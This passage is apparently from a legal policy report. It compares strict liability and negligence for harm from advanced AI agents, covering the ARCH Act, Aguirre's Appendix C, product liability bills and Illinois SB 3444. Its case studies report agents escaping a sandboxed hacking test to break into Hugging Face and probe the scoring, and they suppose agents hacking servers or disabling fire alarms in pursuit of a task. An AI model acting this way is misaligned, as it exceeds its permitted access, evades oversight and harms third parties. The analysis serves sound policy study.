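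Shavell acknowledges that negligence gives potential victims more reason to protect themselves than strict liability does. A pedestrian who expects no compensation may wear reflective clothing at night. He thinks this advantage is usually small, because people already have good reasons to avoid injury and courts can refuse or reduce compensation for careless victims. It is probably small for AI as well. A hospital can back up its records, but its patients can do almost nothing to protect themselves from an agent that attacks its computers.

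### The argument from justice

Some people think a company should pay for the harm it does even if paying changes nobody's behaviour. Ramakrishnan quotes the 1880 English judgment *Powell v. Fall*, which held that "if a person uses a dangerous machine, he should pay for the damage". The machine was a steam traction engine whose sparks had set fire to a haystack. It seemed unfair to leave the farmer with the loss when only the owner benefited from the engine.

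In *Just Strict Liability*, Tilley (2022) argues that even a reasonable company can wrong the people it injures. She thinks the purpose of tort law is to get people to take care of one another. A company that leaves that care to dynamite or an AI system, which cannot care about anybody, gives up its own ability to provide it. In her view, this is a wrong even when the technology is efficient and poses little risk.

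Tilley's argument would justify strict liability for far more systems than Aguirre would apply it to. One of her examples is driverless cars, which Aguirre would leave under negligence because they are narrow. Her reasoning depends on only one of his three traits, autonomy.

The legal scholar George Fletcher has a theory that fits Aguirre's proposal better, though Shavell discusses and rejects it. Fletcher thinks strict liability is appropriate only for one-sided risks. Drivers endanger one another about equally, but a blasting company endangers neighbours who do nothing comparable. AI companies currently impose a one-sided risk too. If almost everybody ran powerful agents, the risk would be more mutual and the argument for strict liability weaker.

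Ramakrishnan believes that justice is central to tort law, but he mostly sets it aside when he compares rules for AI. He thinks preventing a biological catastrophe plausibly matters more than fairness between the two sides of a lawsuit. He also finds that both the law and ordinary moral opinion are divided over when fairness requires strict liability. He adds that a rule can be unfair to third parties if it deprives them of useful tools. These are good reasons in the case of catastrophes, but they largely fail to address smaller accidents. If an agent destroys a shopkeeper's records and nobody was careless, it seems fairer for the company that chose to run the agent to bear the loss than for the shopkeeper to bear it.

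### The two Restatement tests

Judges often consult the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute summarizes and organizes the case law, when they have to classify a new activity. Section 520 of the Second Restatement, published in 1977, lists six factors for a judge to weigh together. The table applies them to a system in the triple intersection.

| Factor | Application |
|---|---|
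| A high degree of risk of some harm | Disputed. Agents have broken into computers, but nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe reliably. |
| The likelihood that the harm will be great | Favours strict liability. An agent with expert skills could attack many targets at once. |
| Inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care | Favours strict liability. Developers cannot predict everything a system will do. |
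| The extent to which the activity is not common | Favours strict liability if the activity is building such systems, but much less if it is using them. |
| Whether the place is inappropriate | Mostly irrelevant. The system can do harm far from the data centre that runs it. |
| The extent to which the dangers outweigh the activity's value to the community | Disputed. Supporters expect new medicines, and Aguirre expects people to lose control. |

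A judge could reasonably decide either way on these factors. A claimant's best evidence might be the companies' own warnings about their products, while the developer's would be all the ways customers already use those products.

Section 20 of the Third Restatement, published in 2010, has a shorter test. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Building a system whose main danger is that it steals money or secrets would fail this test because the system does not threaten physical harm.

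The word "foreseeable" is a difficulty for Henson's argument, because a developer could say that nobody can foresee the risks of a technology that nobody understands. That defense should not work for companies that have publicly warned about bioweapons and runaway agents, since they foresaw the general kind of harm even if they could not have predicted when or how it would happen.

The Third Restatement also dropped the activity's value from the test, so a judge applying it could not excuse a developer on the ground that its system might cure diseases. But it made common usage, previously one of six factors, enough to prevent an activity from counting as abnormally dangerous.

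### How an activity becomes common

Building the most capable AI systems may be common in the legal sense, even though only a handful of companies can train them. Shavell shows that an activity can be common either because a large fraction of the community does it or because its results are everywhere, even if only one company does it. A gas company may qualify because its pipes run under every street. Courts have also found it common to operate a dam, transport hazardous substances, store petroleum products and display fireworks, but they have disagreed about some activities, such as spraying pesticides.

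An AI developer could compare itself to the gas company if its agents worked in most offices. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread quickly to other developers, including foreign ones. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within 18 months. As more companies build such models, a claimant will find it harder to argue that the activity is uncommon.

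Shavell thinks the law should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. If strict liability would make one blasting company train its workers better, it would have the same effect if a hundred other companies were blasting too. Exempting common activities also means that strict liability doesn't cover the dangers people meet most often. Even if driving is as dangerous to cyclists as keeping poisonous snakes is to the owner's neighbours, the American rule imposes strict liability on a few snake owners and exempts millions of drivers.

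One scholar looked at the law of many other countries, including England, France, China and Brazil, and found no similar exemption for common activities. England's highest court has said that storing large quantities of chemicals could carry strict liability even though tanneries commonly do it. The American requirement that the activity be uncommon dates from the first Restatement of Torts in 1938. Its advisers appear to have invented the requirement, perhaps as a convenient way to limit strict liability.

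This is a persuasive reason for legislators to ignore common usage, as they are free to do. It would help a claimant less in a state whose courts follow the Third Restatement, because a trial judge there cannot discard the common-usage half of the test.

### Sellers and users

Ramakrishnan raises another doctrinal obstacle. Courts generally impose this kind of strict liability on people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun maker, Oregon's highest court held that the danger must come from the activity itself, not from improper use. The Third Restatement similarly explains that selling guns is not dangerous in itself. By this reasoning, a company that sells a model to the public is not liable for a terrorist's use of it to make a virus, unless the company was negligent.

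The objection is much weaker when an AI system causes harm without anyone misusing it. Suppose a customer asks an agent to tidy up a database and it breaks into another company's computers to get the password. If the agent runs on the developer's own servers, the developer is more like the owner of an escaped tiger than a gun seller. An agent that escapes during an internal test is an even clearer case, because the developer has not sold it to anybody. A developer that publishes its model's weights is more like a seller, because other people then run the copies.

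The tests for abnormally dangerous activities therefore fit accidents caused by autonomous agents better than crimes committed with AI tools. Legislators who want strict liability for misuse would have to write it into a bill.

### Can negligence reach the decision to release?

Weil's most distinctive claim is that negligence law cannot address some of the harms AI systems may cause. Ramakrishnan quotes it from Weil's July 2026 paper, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*. In a negligence case, Weil writes, the court considers whether the defendant should have taken some further precaution. But an AI system may do harm through "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Weil concludes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" in such a case, because no precaution would have helped.

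Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the system can itself be the careless act. He accepts the economists' point that courts rarely examine how much of an ordinary activity people do. A truck driver who takes a longer route for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find him negligent for it. Society accepts that kind of risk from drivers, but it has not accepted that a company may release a system with a substantial chance of doing serious harm that nobody knows how to prevent.

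Two cases also support his argument. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

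These cases show that Weil's claim is too strong, but not that a victim of AI would often win. The Pennsylvania court's example is a drug that nobody should take, while an AI agent may be useful to millions of people before it injures somebody. In *Bolton v. Stone*, the woman hit by the cricket ball lost because the risk was so small. Shavell quotes the Third Restatement's comment that negligence claims about a defendant's entire activity are uncommon, and Ramakrishnan acknowledges that courts sometimes dismiss them before they reach a jury.

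A jury would also have seen competitors release similar systems, so the developer could argue that it did what every careful company in the industry was doing, and the jury might well accept that. A developer can therefore be found negligent for releasing a system, but not reliably enough for Aguirre, who wants companies to expect to pay damages.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm its model causes, while much of the good goes to people who never pay the company. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner becomes good enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the money. Under a completely general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the wallet's owner, even though it only taught programming. He doubts that any court would accept this.

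Another example is a chatbot that helps doctors and patients with diagnosis. If it invents medical facts, he thinks it may be right to make the developer pay without proof of fault. But even an excellent diagnostician sometimes makes a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and a patient may die as a result. A developer that had to pay for every such mistake might withdraw the chatbot or make it uselessly cautious, even if the chatbot helped far more patients than it harmed.

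The problem also affects small decisions about how a model behaves. Suppose that answering a thousand questions about safe doses of a medicine is worth $5,000 to the people who ask, causes $1,000 of expected harm and earns the developer $100. Society gains $4,000. A strictly liable developer loses $900, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer can let the model answer as long as a court would find that reasonable.

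Shavell would use subsidies to account for benefits to outsiders. If each blasting job does $5,000 of damage but brings outsiders $1,000 of benefits, the company should bear a net cost of $4,000, which it would under strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing towards the damage and blasts too much. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil has proposed grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that benefits outsiders.

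Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change which questions a developer lets its model answer. A developer that received $1 million a year from the government would still lose $900 by answering the thousand questions about medicine, so its model would still refuse. The government would have to pay for particular kinds of useful answers, and it would need a great deal of expertise to set the right payments for everything a general-purpose model can do. He considers such a scheme unlikely and thinks judges should not impose strict liability on the assumption that legislators will create one.

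For chatbots, his side of this argument is more persuasive. A developer could recover some of the cost by raising its prices, but a company that sells monthly subscriptions cannot easily charge more for each risky answer. He also notes that fear of lawsuits probably drove some vaccines off the American market, even though vaccines are among the most useful products.

### Drawing the line around dangerous capabilities

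Supporters could accept all this and limit strict liability to harm from capabilities that are abnormally dangerous in themselves. The developer of the programming tutor would then escape strict liability, but the developer of a model that can design new viruses on its own would not.

Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could draw this line clearly. He compares a model that can carry out a long cyberattack on a power grid, one that can find flaws in sophisticated software, and one that can find flaws only in simple software. These abilities differ in how much harm they are likely to do, not in any fundamental way, so a company needs a stronger reason to release the first model than the last. He thinks a court should consider that directly, as it already does when deciding whether a company was negligent.

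He also thinks the right answer will change over time. Once many criminals have access to AI that can hack, it may be best for a company to publish another such model, because hospitals and banks could use it to find and fix their weaknesses. A court applying negligence could take this into account. Strict liability would make the company pay for every attack that used its model, without considering the attacks that the model helped to prevent.

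This criticism is fair, but a negligence rule only postpones the difficulty. After an accident, a jury would have to decide whether the company had a good enough reason to release the model, and the company could not be sure of the answer beforehand. A statutory list of dangerous capabilities would be cruder, but companies could consult it before releasing a model.

### A malfunction rule within negligence

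Ramakrishnan agrees that victims have trouble proving carelessness. He expects that if a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, the family's lawyers will eventually find evidence of it. But the search costs money and the result is uncertain, so the family may accept a low settlement or never sue.

His solution borrows from an old legal rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. The man could not show what had gone wrong inside, but barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, so the fall was enough evidence against the warehouse.

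Under the proposed rule, a claimant would have to prove that an AI model malfunctioned and that the malfunction caused the injury. The jury could then infer that the developer had been careless, even without expert testimony about its training methods or safety tests. The jury would not have to draw that inference, and the developer could present evidence that it had taken reasonable care. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

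Everything then depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests three possible definitions:

- the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it;
- it violated society's clear and specific expectations about safety;
- it acted against its developer's own specific intentions.

An agent that broke into a stranger's computers while tidying a database would count as malfunctioning under any of these definitions. The last definition might tempt developers to form as few specific intentions as possible, so he would also count intentions that a developer would be negligent not to have. Courts could also leave "malfunction" undefined at first, as they did with "defect" in the early years of product liability.

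A plausible but mistaken diagnosis would not count. Geistfeld (2026), who is working on AI liability for the American Law Institute, draws a similar distinction in product liability. He argues that adequately warned consumers do not expect a product to be risk-free, so an AI can injure someone without malfunctioning.

One objection to making these cases easier is that they would reveal less about how companies behave. Claimants who have to prove carelessness look for internal documents, which can embarrass a company or prompt regulators to act. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. Ramakrishnan thinks claimants would keep looking for such evidence under his rule, because proof of bad conduct can bring them punitive damages. He also thinks it is arguably wrong to make people with strong claims pay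 for investigations that benefit everyone else. But both replies would defend strict liability equally well, since claimants could also seek punitive damages under it.

Under the malfunction rule, the difficulty of proving fault would be a much weaker reason to adopt strict liability. But the rule would not help the victim of an accident that no reasonable company could have prevented. If the developer convinces the jury that both its precautions and its decision to release were reasonable, the victim gets nothing. Ramakrishnan sees an advantage in this, because the chance of escaping liability gives a company a reason to be careful even when the possible damages exceed everything it owns. People who think that whoever creates a risk should pay for the resulting harm would see this outcome as a failure of negligence law.

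### Which objections survive at the triple intersection

Most of Ramakrishnan's examples of useful AI would remain subject to negligence in Aguirre's scheme. The diagnostic chatbot answers questions and leaves treatment to a doctor, and the programming tutor only teaches. Ramakrishnan makes roughly the same distinction as Aguirre, writing that advanced medical diagnosticians are probably good for society even if fully autonomous, generally capable agents are not.

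The suppliers of these tools could still face strict liability, since a small modification might turn a chatbot built on a frontier model into an agent. A hospital's supplier could avoid this risk by using a narrower model, which Aguirre would probably welcome.

Some agents would also bring large benefits that their developers do not capture. An agent that searches free software for security flaws and reports them would protect millions of people who never pay for it, and it could easily have all three traits. But subsidies look more practical here than for chatbots, because a government would not have to value everything the agent could do. It could pay a fixed reward for each serious flaw the agent found, as software companies already do for human researchers.

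Confining the rule to the triple intersection replaces a dispute about which capabilities are dangerous with disputes about how much human oversight is "significant" and how many fields make a "broad range". Aguirre's lines also follow the danger less closely than lines based on dangerous capabilities would. They leave out the narrow virology model, although a bioweapon is the disaster that Future of Life Institute uses to justify strict liability. They also include a sufficiently capable agent that is used only to book business trips. That mistake should cost fairly little, because a company whose agent seldom hurts anyone would seldom have to pay.

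Common usage also remains a serious obstacle for anyone relying on the Third Restatement, because companies already sell the leading agents of late 2026 as ordinary office products. A test case could take years to get through the appeal courts, and by then the developer might be able to show that offices everywhere use agents.

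## Who would be liable, and for which harms

A legislature that accepted the case for strict liability would still have to decide who pays, for which harms, and what a company could do to avoid paying. Aguirre addresses these questions in a short list in Appendix C of *Keep the Future Human*. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which he leads, published a complete bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act). The institute names Alex Tsalidis as the bill's author.

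The ARCH Act is a template with a blank for the state's name, and no legislature appears to have introduced it. The closest introduced bill may be New York's A8833, which would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists it as in committee since January 2026.

Both texts treat building the most powerful AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, but they differ on most of the details.

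| Question | Appendix C | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | companies that create, provide or host the system | frontier developers only |
| Which systems | strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence | able to work in two cognitive domains and to cause a catastrophe; the developer must have done a training run above 10^26 FLOP |
| Which harms | any | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
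| Safe harbours | five | none |
| Executives | personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct; criminal penalties in the worst cases | unclear; no criminal penalties |
| Open weights | no specific rule | strict liability for foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release |
| Contracts that shift liability | no specific rule | void if they make others cover a frontier developer's liability |
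| Injunctions | legislation would say when they are appropriate | the attorney general may seek one |

### Which systems count

The ARCH Act's definition of a frontier model does not depend on autonomy. This closes a gap in Aguirre's scheme, which exempts a passive model that helps a terrorist make a virus. Courts would also not have to decide how much human oversight is "significant".

However, the change weakens Aguirre's plan to steer companies towards tools. The ARCH Act applies the same rule to a company that keeps its model passive as to one that lets its agents run unattended. The first company may still save money, because a passive model probably causes fewer catastrophes, but the Act doesn't otherwise reward its caution.

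The remaining conditions are easier to apply than Aguirre's. The model must be able to perform tasks in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and reasoning, which any modern chatbot can do. It must also be capable of causing a catastrophe. Nobody can measure this well in advance, but after a catastrophe a claimant can point to what happened. The two sides would not need experts to argue about time horizons or the 90th percentile of skilled adults.

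The compute condition applies to the developer, not the model. The Future of Life Institute's summary describes the covered models as those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the text of the bill only requires that the developer has at some time conducted a training run of that size and now controls a frontier model. A company with one huge model is therefore strictly liable for its small ones too, which makes sense because it may have distilled them from the huge one. A company that has always stayed just under the threshold is not strictly liable under the bill, however dangerous its model is. The drafters put the number in square brackets so that each state can choose its own.

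The ARCH Act also has no safe harbour for a developer that submits a safety case. Its main exceptions are for tools with a single well-defined task, for universities and for companies that are not frontier developers. Without a safe harbour, no agency can exempt a dangerous system by mistake, and companies cannot lobby for a generous definition of "passive". But Aguirre expected safe harbours to encourage developers to run tests and keep records. Under the Act, a developer would still want to avoid a catastrophe it had to pay for, but documenting its efforts would not help it in court.

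### Which harms count

Appendix C covers "any harms", from a deleted spreadsheet to a pandemic. The ARCH Act covers only catastrophes and leaves smaller accidents to existing law. The Act's narrower scope partly answers Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability would make developers withdraw useful products over ordinary mistakes.

With any threshold, a small difference in losses can determine whether the developer is strictly liable. If an agent destroys $990 million of property, the owners have to prove that somebody was careless, but at $1.01 billion the developer owes them the full amount regardless of fault. Both sides would therefore spend a great deal on appraisers when losses are close to the threshold.

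Claimants can meet the threshold for deaths by adding up separate accidents, because the bill counts deaths from a single event or from the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over 12 months. If 200 million people asked a chatbot for medical advice, it could easily contribute to 100 deaths a year through plausible mistakes, even if it saved many more people than it killed. The developer would then be strictly liable for all of those deaths, so Ramakrishnan's objection applies after all. Each family would also have the odd burden of proving that the developer's models had killed at least 99 other people within a year.

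Legislators could fix this by counting only deaths from one event or from a series of events with a common cause, such as several attacks by copies of the same agent.

The infrastructure condition has no numerical threshold. It covers "significant disruption" of critical infrastructure as federal law defines it, so a power cut that killed nobody and did $50 million of damage might qualify. For many realistic cyberattacks, this would be the easiest condition to meet. But an agent that stole $2 billion from bank customers might not meet any of the conditions, because a court could decide that stolen money is not damage to property.

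### How three companies would share the damages

Suppose one company trains a large model, a second fine-tunes it into an agent that manages warehouses, and a third runs the agent on its servers. The agent disables the fire alarms in several warehouses to stop them from interrupting deliveries, and a fire causes $2 billion in damage. A court decides that the base developer contributed 60% to the accident, the fine-tuner 30% and the host 10%.

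Under Appendix C, all three companies are jointly and severally liable, so the warehouse owners can collect the whole $2 billion from whichever company has the money. If they collect from the base developer, it can then claim $600 million from the fine-tuner and $200 million from the host. If the fine-tuner goes bankrupt with only $50 million, the base developer recovers $250 million in total and bears $1.75 billion, although its own share was $1.2 billion. If each company had to pay only its own share, the owners would receive $1.45 billion and lose the other $550 million.

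The rule is hardest on hosts. If the base developer were bankrupt too, the host would have to pay $2 billion for an accident to which it contributed 10%. A sensible host would inspect its customers' systems, demand proof of insurance, or refuse to run powerful agents at all. Aguirre would probably welcome this, because it gives a few large cloud companies a reason to police everyone else. Small companies might be unable to find a host.

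Under the ARCH Act, the host is not liable, and neither are resellers, end users or businesses that build the model into their own products. The Act's "chain of development" contains only frontier developers. The base developer owes the whole $2 billion unless the fine-tuner has done a training run above 10^26 FLOP. In that case, the two split the damages in proportion to their contributions, with the base developer owing about $1.33 billion and the fine-tuner about $667 million.

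The Future of Life Institute justifies the exemptions by pointing out that smaller companies have little ability to test or repair a frontier model. That is a good reason to protect a shop that puts a chatbot on its website, but a poor one to protect a fine-tuner that deliberately removes a model's safeguards. Victims could still sue the fine-tuner for negligence, because the bill preserves claims under other laws, but they would have to prove it. Aguirre's counting rules are stricter for the fine-tuner, because they include the base model's compute, so the company could not claim the low-compute safe harbour.

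The ARCH Act also stops developers from passing their liability to customers. It overrides terms of service that limit liability or force victims into arbitration, and it voids any contract that requires somebody "other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify one. Read literally, this would also void a developer's liability insurance, because an insurance policy requires the insurer to indemnify the developer. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, and a one-line exception for insurers would fix it.

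### Executives and injunctions

If a safety manager warns the chief executive in writing that an agent has twice escaped its test environment, and the chief executive releases it anyway, the chief executive could have to pay damages personally for gross negligence under Appendix C and, in an egregious case, could face prosecution. So could board members who knew of the warning and approved the release. But companies commonly reimburse executives for such costs or buy insurance to cover them, and Appendix C does not forbid either practice. A statute that allowed them would lose much of the deterrent effect that Aguirre wants.

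The ARCH Act has no criminal penalties, but it may make executives strictly liable. Its definition of a frontier developer includes any person who controls one "through day-to-day managerial authority" over building or releasing models. The drafters probably had parent companies in mind, but the Act excludes individual board members who lack this authority, which suggests that an individual who has it would count as a developer. On that reading, even a careful chief executive would be liable for the full damage of a catastrophe. Aguirre's version is fairer because it punishes executives only for serious fault.

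Neither text gives a judge much guidance on when to stop a dangerous project. Appendix C would have legislators describe situations in which a system's development poses "a high risk of public harm", but it gives no examples. The ARCH Act lets a state's attorney general seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if critical infrastructure is involved. But the Act only makes developers pay after a catastrophe and prohibits no conduct beforehand, so it is unclear what would count as a violation before anyone was hurt. A clearer law might let a judge halt a test if agents had already escaped from it and the developer could not explain how.

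### Proving causation when somebody misuses a model

Under both texts, claimants must prove causation. The ARCH Act makes this a little easier, because a developer cannot defend itself by showing that its model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

Liability is harder to establish in cases of misuse. Suppose a terrorist gets help from a model, releases a virus and kills 300 people. The families first have to show that the model's help made a difference. The developer will reply that the terrorist could have found the same information in textbooks, and if he was a trained virologist, that may well be true. Records of his conversations with the model would be the best evidence.

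The developer would also argue that it did not cause a murder that somebody else chose to commit. The Second Restatement extends strict liability for dangerous activities to harm caused by a third party's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct, but it does not mention deliberate crimes. Some courts have gone further. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's highest court held the companies responsible for a store of explosives strictly liable after thieves blew it up to hide a theft. A claimant could argue that a model's dangerous knowledge is like those explosives. The developer would reply that it is more like a gun seller, who is generally not strictly liable for a buyer's crimes.

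The ARCH Act applies to catastrophic harm "caused by" a frontier model, but it does not specify, as it should, whether a model causes what a criminal does with its help. FLI's main example of a catastrophe is a model that helps develop a bioweapon, so the drafters presumably thought that it does. An Illinois bill that would protect developers is clearer, because it covers harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model. The ARCH Act could use the same wording. Appendix C covers harm from a model's "outputs" as well as its actions, which helps the families, but it does not deal with a third party's crime either.

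Some scholars would divide responsibility according to what the person and the AI each contributed. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts reconstruct how the two planned the harmful act together. It accepts that strict liability would compensate victims better where no evidence of the interaction exists. Such evidence will often be missing with open-weight models, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can delete the records.

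The ARCH Act's rule for open weights makes the developer strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes from any use of the released model, or of models that others derive from it. The harm must occur within five years of the release. A company that released a model in January 2028 would be liable for a foreseeable attack in 2032 but apparently not for one in 2034.

This rule is meant to be strict, but it is more lenient than the general rule in two respects. A developer that keeps its weights private is liable for all catastrophic harm, whether or not it was foreseeable and however old the model is. One would expect the rule for published weights to be stricter, since nobody can recall them. A five-year limit might still be reasonable if everyone had much stronger models by then, because an old model would add little to what criminals could already do. The limit would make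 less sense for a model that could design viruses, because that model would still be dangerous after five years.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to isolate them. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Suppose Hugging Face spent $5 million on investigators, repairs and extra work by its staff, and sued.

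*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that AI autonomy protects developers from negligence claims by obscuring what they could foresee and what care they owed. That is less of a problem here, because a company that tests agents for hacking ability can foresee that they might hack somebody. METR also found that the supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and a jury could reasonably ask why OpenAI had not noticed. OpenAI has accepted that its agents were responsible, so causation would be fairly easy to prove.

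The main obstacle would be that American courts often refuse to compensate financial losses in negligence cases where nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Hugging Face would argue that altered files and compromised servers are damaged property, and courts have been inconsistent about this. The company would have a strong case on fault but might recover only part of its $5 million loss.

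Existing product liability law would probably give it less. A bystander can sue over a defective product, but the rule is aimed at companies that sell or distribute the product, and OpenAI was using the agents itself in a test.

Appendix C would suit Hugging Face best. Strict liability would apply to operating the system as well as creating it, so it would not matter that the agents were being tested. Hugging Face would need to show only that the agents had caused its losses, and a statute that kept the words "any harms" might cover purely financial losses. If OpenAI had rented servers from a cloud company, that company might be liable too. OpenAI could dispute whether the agents were expert across a "broad range" of tasks, or claim the safe harbour for low-compute systems, but it could hardly claim the one for passive systems.

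Hugging Face would probably recover nothing under the ARCH Act. No one died, and there is no sign of anything close to $1 billion in property damage. Hugging Face could argue that it falls under the infrastructure condition because many companies depend on it. That condition extends to assets whose disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on a state's economic stability, but the agents that broke in are not known to have caused disruption on that scale. Hugging Face would still have its ordinary negligence claim, which the ARCH Act preserves.

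The ARCH Act does not increase what developers pay for accidents short of a catastrophe, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to make companies more careful before one happens. An agent that escapes and does $5 million of damage is a warning of what a more capable one might do. Under Appendix C, the developer pays for each such accident, and its insurers and investors notice.

### Treating a model as a product

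The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would help Hugging Face more. It declares frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. The victim must prove a defect, but the harm does not have to be catastrophic. Anyone who operates a model for their own use counts as a "deployer", and deployers of a defective model can be liable together with its developer. Hugging Face could therefore argue that OpenAI was liable even though OpenAI had not sold the agents. Hugging Face would still have difficulty recovering purely financial losses, because the bill relies on each state's existing product liability law.

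To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether people could control it in practice, whether the developer had reasonable security, and whether the developer had tested it properly before release. A control that nobody could use would count for little. If an agent made 500 decisions a minute, for example, a court could still find it defective even if a person had a button to reject each one. The bill therefore addresses rubber-stamping more directly than Aguirre does.

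Developers would also have to keep test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have counted against the developer. This would give victims some of the help that strict liability offers, and it would encourage record-keeping, as Aguirre intended his safe harbours to do.

The bill spreads liability more widely than the ARCH Act does. In the warehouse example, the base developer, the fine-tuner and the host could all be jointly and severally liable if the agent was defective and each had helped to cause the fire. The base developer could avoid liability by proving that the fine-tuner had substantially altered the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would a change that the developer should have known its release would enable.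 A company that publishes its weights could therefore seldom avoid liability by blaming people who strip out the safeguards. The bill also voids contracts that make other companies involved in building, distributing or using the model cover the developer's liability, but it does not void insurance contracts.

Members of Congress have mostly favoured product liability as well. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes it as creating a federal right to sue for product liability when an AI system causes harm. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, broken promises about a product and strict liability. A company that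 only deploys a system would be liable if it modified or misused the system. Otherwise, it could ask the court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent.

The last rule is a useful compromise between Appendix C and the ARCH Act. In the warehouse example, the host would leave the case as long as the base developer could pay, but the owners could pursue the host if the base developer went bankrupt. Mondaq also reports that the bill would apply to harm that occurred before it was enacted, which raises questions of fairness. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, so a state could presumably add its own strict liability for catastrophes.

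Other politicians have proposed similar rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft in March 2026 that combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that a developer and a deployer would be jointly and severally liable if both had contributed to the harm. Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026) reports that a House Democrat circulated another draft in October to make it easier to sue AI developers. The same month, a New Jersey committee approved a bill that would treat chatbots as products and apply strict liability standards. Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) notes that neither house has passed it. The bill would impose a duty to prevent injury to a chatbot's users, so it would offer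 little to a bystander such as Hugging Face.

### Protecting developers in Illinois and California

Illinois considered a bill that would have done almost the reverse of the ARCH Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations or over $100 million of compute to train. It defined a "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

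Under SB 3444, a developer would not have been liable for large-scale harm unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol, followed it and published a transparency report. Suppose an agent attacks a chemical plant and kills 300 people, and the developer met these conditions but was careless, though not reckless. Under existing law, the families could recover damages by proving negligence, and under the ARCH Act they would not have to prove it. Under SB 3444, they would get nothing from the developer, although the family of a single victim of a smaller accident could still sue for negligence.

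Publishing a safety protocol also proves much less than qualifying for one of Aguirre's safe harbours. The developer would write its own protocol, and nobody would have to approve it. The bill even excused a developer from the publishing requirements if the developer foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reported that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill SB3444 and said it wanted a consistent safety framework across the states. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill never reached a vote. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the committee deadline was postponed three times, and the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May.

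Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which both companies supported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo annual independent audits. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, and that legislators amended the bill to specify that it gives private citizens no new right to sue. Victims in Illinois can therefore still sue for negligence, but the law does not let them sue under strict liability.

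The first version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would also have shielded a developer from claims for injury and property damage if a private organization had certified its model, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear the loss. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Business groups and lawyers who represent consumers both opposed the bill.

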